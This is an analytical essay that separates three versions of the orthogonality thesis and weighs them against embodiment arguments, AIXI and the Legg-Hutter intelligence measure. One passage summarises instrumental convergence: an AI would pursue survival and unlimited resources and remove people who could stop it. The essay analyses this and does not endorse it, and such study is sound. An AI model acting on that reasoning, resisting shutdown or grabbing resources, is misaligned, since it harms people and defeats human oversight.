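# Three strengths of the orthogonality thesis and how each fares against arguments from embodiment

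## What the orthogonality thesis says and what counts as a body

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that almost any degree of intelligence can go together with almost any ultimate goal. If this is right, knowing how capable an agent is reveals very little about what it is trying to do. A very capable machine might care about human welfare, or about nothing except the number of paperclips in existence. The name comes from geometry, where two axes are orthogonal when they stand at right angles, so that a point can move along one without moving along the other.

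Every agent has a body of some kind, though, and many philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that bodies shape minds. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not settle an agent's goals. Whether the fact that every agent has a body refutes this depends on the version of the thesis and on what "body" means, since people have used the word for a computer chip, a robot's arm and an animal's metabolism.

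### The claim and its purpose

*The Superintelligent Will* (Nick Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis. It describes intelligence and final goals as axes along which "possible agents can freely vary", so that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" could go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, a machine whose final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay might also want faster computers, but only because they would help it count.

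Under this narrow definition, an agent can be intelligent even if its preferences are irrational. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain as most people do unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis is only about planning.

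The same definition helps against an objection that the philosopher John Danaher sets out in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book. The objection is that some true beliefs, especially moral ones, may motivate anyone who holds them. If greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, a superintelligent agent would have to acquire certain goals and lose others. Danaher finds three replies in Bostrom: a strong enough standing desire could override such beliefs, skill at planning may not require them, and a machine might have nothing that works like a belief or a desire. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reject the first reply, arguing that moral beliefs would override the desire instead. He finds it harder to rebut the second reply, that planning skill need not bring true moral beliefs. But that reply depends on the narrow definition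 of intelligence, so anyone who defines intelligence more broadly is arguing about a different thesis.

Bostrom meant the thesis to correct the habit of reading human motives into machines. He suggests that humans form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, where Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are near neighbours. We might expect an alien that had evolved to care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. So we can't assume that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity.

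He pairs this with a separate claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as their own survival, better technology and more resources. Together, the two claims imply that a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove anything that might stop it, including people. The orthogonality thesis contributes only part of this warning, namely that being clever enough to be dangerous would not make a machine too wise to want something so pointless.

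Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains two hedges. "In principle" limits it to what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may still be hard in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. "More or less" leaves room for exceptions, a few of which he lists. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take this phrase to mean that the thesis describes what one should typically expect to be possible. They also point out that "can freely vary" is ambiguous. It could mean that in any given environment nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible, or only that for nearly every pairing there is some environment that allows it. Their counterexamples, machines that rewrite their goals so that powerful rivals will trust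 them, count only against the first reading.

Critics often leave out the hedges. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives the claim as "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal". *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), a preprint by the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett, tries to refute the thesis with an argument from embodiment. It states the thesis as the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, although its first version called this the "strong" thesis. The hedges matter because one clear exception would refute a claim about "any" goal, but a claim about "more or less any" goal could still hold with quite a few. This makes the hedged version harder to refute but also vague, because nobody has said how many exceptions would be too many.

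### Programs, interpreters and AIXI

Arguments about the bodies of machines use terms from computer science. A program is a set of instructions that does nothing on its own. An interpreter carries out the instructions, and it can be a chip, another piece of software, or a purely abstract machine. Running the program on the interpreter yields a policy, a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has perceived and done so far.

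Suppose two friends write a one-line program, `print(7/2)`, to split a £7 bill. The same program prints 3 on a computer with Python 2 and 3.5 on a computer with Python 3. Python 2, an old version of a common programming language, discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a short survey of the field, has a notation for this. Let $f_1$ be the software, $f_2$ the hardware that turns software into behaviour, and $f_3$ the environment, which marks behaviour as a success (1) or a failure (0). Whether the agent succeeds is then the value of

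$$f_3(f_2(f_1)).$$

In the case of the bill, $f_1$ is the line of code, $f_2$ is the computer with its version of Python, and $f_3$ is the restaurant, which charges £7 in total. With Python 3, each friend pays £3.50 and the value is 1. With Python 2, they pay £6 in total and the value is 0. If $f_3$ is instead a café where everyone must pay in pound coins and the owner waives the remainder, Python 3 gives 0 and Python 2 gives 1. The value therefore can't be predicted from $f_1$ alone.

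The most general interpreter is a universal Turing machine (UTM). A Turing machine is an idealised computer with very simple parts and unlimited memory. Most Turing machines do a single job, but a universal one can do the job of any other if given a description of that machine in its own code. There are infinitely many UTMs. A program that is short in one UTM's code may be long in another's, and the same string of symbols may produce quite different behaviour on the two.

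UTMs enter the debate through AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as working in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is just a number: in chess it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI starts out with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every program $q$ that could be producing what it perceives, drops those that conflict with its history, and favours the shorter ones among the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over its lifetime of $m$ cycles. In one line:

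$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, and each extra bit halves the weight of a candidate world, so a world that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. $U$ is a universal Turing machine that runs $q$ with the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that would follow if $q$ were the real world. The alternating maxima and sums describe how the agent plans to the end of its life, by repeatedly choosing the best action and averaging over the observations and rewards that might follow. No real computer can do all this. AIXI is only "limit-computable", meaning a machine could keep revising its output until it settled on the right answer, but could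 never determine that it had settled.

Goals enter AIXI only through the reward. Rewarding paperclips instead of chess wins leaves the formula unchanged, so AIXI looks like a formal statement of the orthogonality thesis. But the formula also depends on a universal Turing machine, $U$, which Hutter lets be "any reasonable U". Changing $U$ changes the length of the programs that describe each world, and so changes the weight AIXI gives that world. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, treats this dependence as a symptom of a wider mistake he calls computational dualism, which is to think of software as a mind separate from the hardware that interprets it. On his account, AI researchers have given a Turing machine the role Descartes gave the pineal gland, as the place where mind and body meet.

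### Three senses of "body"

In Bennett's work "body" chiefly means the interpreter. The preprint against the thesis calls a UTM "a form of embodiment", and the survey likens $f_1$ and $f_2$ to mind and body. His usage varies a little, since the 2023 paper has the same three functions but puts the body in $f_3$ with the rest of the environment. Calling $U$ the body of AIXI is also a little odd, because in Hutter's formula $U$ runs the candidate worlds, and nothing in the formula runs AIXI. The choice of $U$ affects what AIXI does by settling which worlds count as simple, so $U$ looks more like a set of built-in expectations than a processor.

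Roboticists and most psychologists use "body" in a more familiar sense, to mean the sensors and effectors through which an agent takes in the world and acts on it, such as eyes and hands or cameras and motors. These can vary while the interpreter stays the same. Two robots with identical chips and code, one on wheels and the other with arms, would differ in what they could learn and do.

A body in the engineer's sense is everything that turns a program into behaviour, namely the memory, interpreter, sensors and effectors. An engineer can hold it fixed while changing the program. Bostrom seems to assume something like this when he remarks that software agents "can easily switch bodies". The remark presupposes that the agent keeps its abilities and goals when it moves, which a critic of computational dualism doubts.

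A living organism is a body in a further sense, because it has to keep itself going. It must find food, repair damage and hold its temperature, or it will eventually die. Some philosophers think that this inner upkeep matters to the mind, as well as limbs and sense organs. Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, argues that artificial systems will have to be "internally embodied" to be cognitive in the way humans are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) ties upkeep directly to goals, on the grounds that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

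A thought experiment of Hutter's separates the senses. He imagines ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with AIXI for a brain. Its observations come from a camera and a microphone, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its reward mixes the approval of a teacher with the robot's own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its parts. Here $U$ is separate from the camera and motors. The battery powers the robot, but its level counts towards the reward only because a designer decided that it should. If a different designer left it out, the robot would still stop moving when the charge ran out, but it would have no final goal of staying charged. It is much less clear whether an organism's needs could be separated so neatly from its goals.

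### What embodied cognition holds

Embodied cognition is a loose family of research programmes across psychology, philosophy, linguistics and robotics. They share a dissatisfaction with the older picture of the mind as computation in the brain, with the body supplying inputs and carrying out commands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011), cognition is embodied when the body beyond the brain plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role" in it. This definition covers both the claim that the body significantly affects cognition and the much stronger claim that the body is part of cognition.

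A later entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, uses a scone to explain the difference between a cause and a constituent. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is an ingredient. Likewise, the body might only help cause thinking, like the oven, or it might also be part of what thinking consists of, like the baking powder.

Much of the evidence fits the modest, causal reading. Children are better at working out a quarter of eight when they can handle pieces of pie than when they only look at them. This shows that using their hands helps, but not that their hands are part of the calculation. A somewhat bolder claim is that bodies limit the concepts a creature can acquire. A long, flat animal that moved backwards might have a very different notion of "in front of" from a human's, or none.

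The constitutive claim is the contested one. Its best-known illustration comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a museum's address in a notebook, while Inga keeps it in her head. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being connected to a process does not make something part of it. Their example is a bowling ball, whose spinning depends on the alley's surface but does not extend into the floor. Defenders of the claim answer that they need only count the floor as part of the system that produces the spin.

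Lawrence Shapiro's objection bears more closely on orthogonality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the argument from Otto works only because computation is "hardware neutral" and paper and neurons can play the same computational role. Such an argument extends the mind beyond the skull, but it also makes the particular body matter less. Anyone who relies on it will therefore struggle to argue that intelligence requires a biological body.

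Neither reading is a claim about goals. If the body only helps thinking, a different body might help in a different way, and no pairing of intelligence and goal is ruled out. If the body is part of the mind, it is doubtful that the same intelligence could move unchanged from body to body, but a conclusion about what the agent wants still requires a further premise. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* supplies one for human beings. It argues that research on embodiment suggests human intelligence is tightly bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that the idea of a "pure intelligence" without the body's constraints comes from flawed intuition. That may well be right about people, but Bostrom already grants that human minds sit close together in the space of possible minds, and he would expect them to share a bundle of motives. To count against him, the evidence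 would have to show that the bundle cannot be separated in anything built differently.

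## How to tell which of the three claims is being made

Evidence about human bodies counts against the orthogonality thesis only if it carries over to agents built differently from people. Such agents could differ from people only in their program, only in their body, or in both. This gives three versions of the thesis, and an argument from embodiment that refutes one may not refute the other two.

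### The three claims in words

The strongest version, the representation-free claim, is that a program's intelligence depends only on the program, so it is the same in every body, and that in every body any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If this were true, someone could tell from an agent's code how intelligent it was without knowing what machine it would run on.

The free-body claim is only that, for every final goal and every level of intelligence, some combination of body and program has both. This is compatible with the view that intelligence depends on the body and the program together. A brilliant agent whose goal is to count sand grains might need a very different body from one whose goal is to make paperclips.

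The fixed-body claim is about one particular body, such as a robot whose owner can replace the program but not the memory, interpreter, sensors or motors. This robot may be unable to hold some goals or reach some levels of intelligence. The claim is that every goal it can hold can be combined with every level of intelligence it can reach.

None of these claims has a standard name, and the usual wordings of the thesis rarely mention bodies, so a reader has to work out which one an author means.

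### A lamp with three kinds of wiring

Suppose a lamp has a program that reads a request, either "on" or "off", and sends a signal, also "on" or "off", along a wire to the bulb. The wiring is the lamp's body. Straight wiring delivers the signal unchanged, crossed wiring reverses it, and broken wiring keeps the bulb off whatever the program sends. One possible program sends the request unchanged as its signal, and another sends the opposite. The score is how many of the two requests the bulb fulfils.

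| Program | Straight wiring | Crossed wiring | Stuck at off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Reverses the request | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The broken lamp scores 1 because it is dark anyway when someone asks for "off".

If these scores measured intelligence, the representation-free claim would require each row to show the same number in every column, because the score would depend on the program and not on the wiring. The numbers in both rows vary. A program that ignored the request and always sent "on" would score 1 in every column, but only because it would perform equally badly in all of them. The claim would also require some program to score 2 with the broken lamp, and none can.

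The other two claims require a second goal besides obedience. Here that goal is defiance, where the bulb does the opposite of the request. A lamp's defiance score is 2 minus its obedience score, so the reversing program in straight wiring scores 2 for defiance. The free-body claim holds if, for each goal, a score of 2 appears in any column of the table.

The fixed-body claim is tested one column at a time. In straight wiring, the repeating program gets full marks for obedience and the reversing program gets full marks for defiance, so this body allows full success at either goal. In the broken lamp, no program scores more than 1 for either. The ceiling for a goal in a given body is the best score any program can reach. Broken wiring lowers the ceiling for both goals by the same amount, so it makes the lamp worse without favoring either goal.

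### What counts as a level of intelligence

The lamp also shows why we shouldn't measure an agent's intelligence by its success at its own final goal. In crossed wiring, the repeating program fails completely if we credit it with the goal of obeying, but succeeds completely if we credit it with the goal of disobeying. Similarly, an agent that wanted only to stay switched off would count as highly intelligent by this measure, while one that wanted to cure every disease would probably count as unintelligent.

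There is also no obvious way to compare raw scores for different goals, since nobody can say how many paperclips equal one digit of pi. We could divide each agent's score by the ceiling for its goal in its body, but because the ceiling is the best score any program can reach, every goal would then have a program that scores 100 per cent. At the top of the scale, the fixed-body claim would be true by definition, so no argument from embodiment could refute it, but it would also have no content. It would hold even for the broken lamp, where the ceiling for obedience is 1 and every program reaches it, so every program counts as perfectly intelligent.

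A better test measures skill at tasks that agents take up as means to their final goals. We could set every agent the same wide range of tasks, such as finding a route across a strange city, proving a theorem and haggling over a car, and reward good work with more of whatever the agent wants. The paperclip-maker would get wire and the pi-calculator would get computer time. An agent's level is how well it does across all the tasks. Its final goal gives it a reason to try but doesn't affect its score. On this measure the fixed-body claim can be false. For example, it would be false of a robot that could run good theorem-provers and could also run programs that want staples, if every good theorem-prover it could run wanted paperclips.

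This is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. He adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain, so a few bad marks may be only weak evidence against its intelligence. The test has gaps. For example, an agent whose final goal was to be stupid would have no reason to try to do well, so we could learn little about its skill from its marks.

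The test also depends on which tasks are chosen. If they include tennis, a robot without arms will do badly whatever program it runs. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person. He suggests limiting the tasks to those that people can do over the internet, such as composing ironic limericks, to avoid "worrying about robot bodies and such-like". The results then no longer depend on limbs, but they still depend on the memory and the interpreter. For example, a program may write worse limericks on a machine with too little memory to hold a dictionary.

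Some definitions of intelligence settle part of the argument in advance. Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), treats intelligence as adaptability. All else being equal, a system that needs more resources to reach a given level of performance counts as less intelligent. By that standard, a program on an inefficient chip is less intelligent than the same program on an efficient one, so intelligence can't belong to the program alone. Someone who defines intelligence as skill across tasks may well reach the same conclusion, but will need a separate argument for it.

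### The claims in symbols

Write $b$ for a body, $p$ for a program, $g$ for a final goal and $n$ for a level of intelligence. Running $p$ in $b$ produces an agent. Let $F(b,p)$ be that agent's final goal and $I(b,p)$ its level. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is at least one". The free-body claim is then

$$\forall g\;\forall n\;\exists b\;\exists p:\quad F(b,p)=g\ \text{ and }\ I(b,p)=n.$$

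For the fixed-body claim, choose a body $b$. Let $G_b$ be the set of goals that at least one program pursues in that body, however badly, and let $N_b$ be the set of levels that at least one program reaches in it, whatever its goal. The claim about $b$ is

$$\forall g\in G_b\;\forall n\in N_b\;\exists p:\quad F(b,p)=g\ \text{ and }\ I(b,p)=n.$$

The fixed-body claim is that for any goal a given robot can hold and any level of intelligence it can reach, some program gives the robot both.

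The representation-free claim needs two lines, one for each of its parts:

$$I(b,p)=I(b',p)\quad\text{for all bodies } b,\,b' \text{ and all programs } p;$$

$$\forall b\;\forall g\;\forall n\;\exists p:\quad F(b,p)=g\ \text{ and }\ I(b,p)=n.$$

Anyone who keeps Bostrom's "more or less" should read "for every goal" as "for nearly every goal" throughout.

### Which claims imply which

The representation-free claim implies the other two. If every body allows every combination of goal and level, then so does any particular body, which gives the fixed-body claim. And if at least one body exists, each combination exists somewhere, which gives the free-body claim. Both inferences use only the second line of the representation-free claim. A critic who disproves the first line, by showing that intelligence varies with the body, therefore refutes the representation-free claim but not the two weaker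 ones.

A strong enough fixed-body claim also implies the free-body claim. If a single machine could combine any goal with any level of intelligence, the free-body claim would be true, because that machine would serve for every combination. The reverse doesn't follow, since each combination might need a different machine, just as each room in a hotel might need a different key.

Because real machines have limits, we might count only the goals that a given body can hold, and then neither of the weaker claims implies the other. Suppose that agents in every possible body could want either paperclips or staples, at any level of intelligence, but nothing else. The fixed-body claim would be true of every body, but the free-body claim would be false because no agent could want to count sand.

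Now suppose instead that paperclips and staples were the only goals, that agents were either clever or dim, and that there were two makes of robot. In the first make, all the clever programs had paperclips as their goal and all the dim ones had staples. In the second, the goals were reversed. The free-body claim would be true, because each combination of intelligence and goal would exist in one make or the other. But the fixed-body claim would be false of both makes, because in each one you could tell a program's goal from how clever it was.

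The claims differ in what it takes to refute them. A single program whose intelligence changes when it moves to another body would refute the representation-free claim. To refute a fixed-body claim, a critic must find a goal the robot can hold and a level of intelligence it can reach, and show that no program for that robot combines the two. The free-body claim is much harder to refute, because a critic would have to name a goal and a level of intelligence and show that no program combines them in any possible body, not just in the bodies built so far.

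### Five questions to ask of any wording

To find out which claim an author is making, it helps to ask:

1. What does the author hold fixed? It might be one body, one design, or nothing.
2. What may vary? It might be the program alone, or the program and the body together.
3. Which goals does the author admit?
4. How does the author measure skill?
5. Is the claim that a combination exists, that it costs nothing extra, or that it is likely?

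It is not always obvious what an author holds fixed, because one author may count as part of the body what another counts as part of the program. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry that sets out the views of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI. Designers can make AIXI-tl care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, but it would be hard to make it care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world. If we hold the whole design fixed and change only the reward, we can't give it a goal about diamonds. If we hold only the computer fixed, we can replace AIXI-tl with another program. The limit comes from AIXI-tl's design, so it isn't evidence about whether the same computer could run a program that cared about diamonds.

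The choice of which goals to admit can make the thesis empty. A commenter on the Arbital entry complains that its defenders exclude circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. There may be further restrictions that nobody has discovered yet. The commenter argues that if "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology. The fixed-body claim could become empty in the same way, so $G_b$ has to include every goal that some program, even a very stupid one, pursues in the body. If it included only the goals that clever programs could pursue there, the claim could not fail at the high levels that people worry about.

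*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often confuse two of the three claims (existence, cost and likelihood). It distinguishes between the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible, the claim that unfriendly AI is reasonably likely, and the claim that intelligence and motivation are almost wholly unrelated. It attributes the confusion partly to the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In one informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and motivation have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible in theory. The samples are tiny and the wording seems to have affected the answers, but the polls suggest that the confusion is real.

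Each of the three claims about bodies could be about what is possible or about what is likely. Suppose a factory gives 99 lamps in 100 straight wiring. Anyone who finds the repeating program in one of its lamps can be fairly sure that the lamp is obedient. A defiant lamp with the same program is still possible, and the factory occasionally makes one.

### Sorting the standard wordings

Bostrom's thesis is about "possible agents", and he describes each point on his graph of intelligence and motivation as a logically possible artificial agent. Two points don't have to share a body, so this is the free-body claim. The exceptions he lists fit that reading. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. Motivations may count as an agent's own only if they play a working part in its decisions, which takes processing power. An intelligent agent with an urgent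 desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

His other phrases point to different claims. "Freely vary" suggests sliding a single agent along an axis. So does his remark that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal, which brings to mind one planner with a slot for the goal. Both are closer to the fixed-body claim. His comment that software agents can easily switch bodies is closer to the first part of the representation-free claim. But he makes it in passing, while arguing that an agent can care more about keeping its final goals than about surviving, and the thesis doesn't depend on this comment.

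Armstrong is more explicit and says that the thesis, taken literally, is false because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims only that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any other final goal. He leaves out lower levels of intelligence because an agent can always be made stupider. He doesn't argue that intelligence and goals can vary freely in any dynamic sense, and he defines an AI as an algorithm running on "some device". His thesis is therefore a free-body claim that covers fewer goals.

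Armstrong then asks whether such agents can exist in theory and whether people could build them. For agents that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that this could mean either that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible or that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. The post guesses that he meant the first, which seems right because the rest of his paper is about what can exist or what people could build.

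Armstrong comes closest to the fixed-body claim when he considers an AI with a separate utility function, a component that assigns a value to each outcome. He says the thesis would be trivially true for such an AI, because one could simply swap that component for another. But he sets these designs aside because neural networks and humans have no component one could swap so neatly.

The Arbital entry distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, there is an agent "somewhere in the design space" that pursues it. This is again the free-body claim. The entry states that the thesis is about the whole space of designs and need not hold for every architecture. It covers only tractable goals, which excludes making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also mentions an "ultraweak" version, which seems to require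 only that some mind, however feeble or defective, has the goal. That version drops the levels of intelligence and would give almost no one cause for concern.

In the strong form, the agent needn't be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" either. The only difficulty in building it is working out how to achieve its goal. This is the no-extra-cost reading, a stricter form of the free-body claim. Suppose an agent found it especially hard to ensure that it would keep wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wanted them. That extra difficulty would make the strong form false. The weak form could still be true, because such an agent might exist despite the difficulty.

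How large a handicap would refute the strong form depends on how skill is measured. In the comments on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks whether "arbitrarily powerful" covers a dumb search with enormous computing power, or whether the agent must also be efficient. Yudkowsky proposes that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the efficiency gap shrinks to nothing as the agents become more sophisticated. Both compare agents with equal resources, which fixes part of the body but leaves the rest of the design open.

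The same entry claims that at least one feasible way of building advanced agents leaves its users free to choose the agent's goal. This has the structure of an ambitious fixed-body claim, because a single method has to work for every goal. It is much more useful to an engineer than the free-body claim, and it could be false even if the free-body claim were true.

None of these authors states the representation-free claim, but it is the one that Bennett's preprint most directly contradicts. The "strong" thesis, as he states it, is that intelligence and goals are independent, and it doesn't mention bodies or cost. He first argues that an agent's interpreter determines everything the agent does, which would be an objection to the view that a program has a fixed level of intelligence of its own. His doctoral thesis has the same target. It compares software to a script, hardware to an actor and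 the environment to a stage, and says that a different actor or stage makes a different show. A defender of the free-body claim could agree with all of this and ask only for suitable hardware.

Bennett's second step is that bodies favour some goals over others. This bears more closely on the fixed-body claim, although a body might favour a goal by making a high level of success at it possible, without making the programs that pursue it any cleverer. He also says that every policy can be optimal in the right body, which lets the body vary, much as the free-body claim does.

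"Strong" means different things in the two debates. Yudkowsky's strong thesis is about how hard an agent is to build, and it leaves the designer free to choose the body, whereas the one Bennett describes says without qualification that intelligence and goals are independent. If Bennett were attacking Yudkowsky's strong form, we would expect him to argue that a clever paperclip-maker must be harder to build than the task of making paperclips requires, but his abstract contains no such argument.

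## Testing the strongest claim: can intelligence be measured without a body?

If a program had the same intelligence in every body, we should be able to measure that intelligence without mentioning a body. The best-known attempt is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula that allows any kind of sensors or effectors and places no limits on what goes on inside the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as a formal, quantitative definition of machine intelligence.

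### The Legg-Hutter formula

The agent and its environment interact in cycles, as in Hutter's model of AIXI. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so every environment is also a task.

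An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

The score is $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in $E$, weighted by program length as in AIXI.

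The environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to capture Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. An agent does well on their measure if it succeeds in many simple environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. AIXI gets the highest score.

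The formula doesn't mention a body, but it does depend on a machine. Written out in full, the complexity of an environment is

$$K(\mu)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p):U(p)=\mu\},$$

where $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length, and $U(p)=\mu$ means that $p$ describes $\mu$ in the code of $U$. This $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing it changes the weights, as it does for AIXI, and so changes the scores.

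The formula does not include the agent's own interpreter, because $\pi$ is a policy and not a program. Some interpreter has already turned a program into behaviour by the time we measure $\pi$. A program's score therefore depends on both the machine that runs it and the machine that sets the weights.

### How a change of code reverses a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market stall where the agent has to haggle. One agent, Rat, has an expected reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 at the stall. Another, Trader, has an expected reward of 0.4 in the maze and 0.6 at the stall. On machine $U$, the shortest description of the maze is 1 bit long and the shortest description of the stall is 3 bits. On machine $U'$, the lengths are swapped.

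| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of stall | Rat's score | Trader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| $U'$ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.200 | 0.350 |

Rat is more intelligent according to $U$ and Trader according to $U'$, although both behave as before. Real environments take much longer programs to describe, but this doesn't change the ranking, because adding 1,000 bits to every description would shrink all four scores by the same factor.

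Legg and Hutter concede that agents' relative intelligence can change with the reference machine, although they also list objectivity among the measure's virtues. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machines are simple.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

They had some reason for optimism, because a similar problem in the theory of prediction turns out to be fairly harmless. If $U'$ needs an interpreter of 500 bits to imitate $U$, then whatever $U$ can describe in 100 bits, $U'$ can describe in at most 600. The same holds in the other direction, perhaps with an interpreter of a different length. So there is a constant $c$ such that

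$$|K_U(\mu)-K_{U'}(\mu)|\le c\quad\text{for every }\mu.$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the two machines but not on what they describe.

Hutter based AIXI on Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which weighs candidate programs in the same way. When the method predicts an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that some program generates, the number of mistakes it makes is at most roughly the length of the shortest such program. With the lengths above, changing the machine would raise the limit from about 100 mistakes to about 600. That is a lot of mistakes, but from some point on every prediction is right.

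A bad start does no lasting harm because the next symbol arrives whatever the predictor guessed. A forecaster who promises sunshine still gets wet.

Even here, a constant can have a large effect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers trained predictors that only approximate Solomonoff's method. Changing the machine preserves the form of their average-case guarantee, and the new constants don't depend on the environment or on how long the predictor runs. But one term in the guarantee multiplies the predictor's approximation error by $4^{c}$, which is about a million when $c$ is only 10 bits.

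The constant causes a similar problem for the Legg-Hutter measure. The measure uses code lengths as exponents, so a difference of $c$ bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{c}$. In the example of Rat and Trader, a difference of 2 bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

### Why the reassurance fails for an agent that acts

In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) traces the trouble with AIXI to its being active, while Solomonoff's predictor is passive. An active agent learns only the consequences of the actions it takes. Someone convinced that the restaurant across the road will poison them never eats there, and so never learns that the food is good. Similarly, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of the actions it avoids.

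The choice of universal machine determines AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to possible worlds before it has seen anything. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that some choices produce very bad priors. Their main construction, a "dogmatic prior", can make AIXI stick to almost any habit.

Take any policy $\pi$ that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. Let $\xi$ be the ordinary weighted mixture of all computable worlds. Now imagine a world $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this second condition "hell". The dogmatic prior is

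$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This prior still gives some weight to every computable world, so it still counts as universal.

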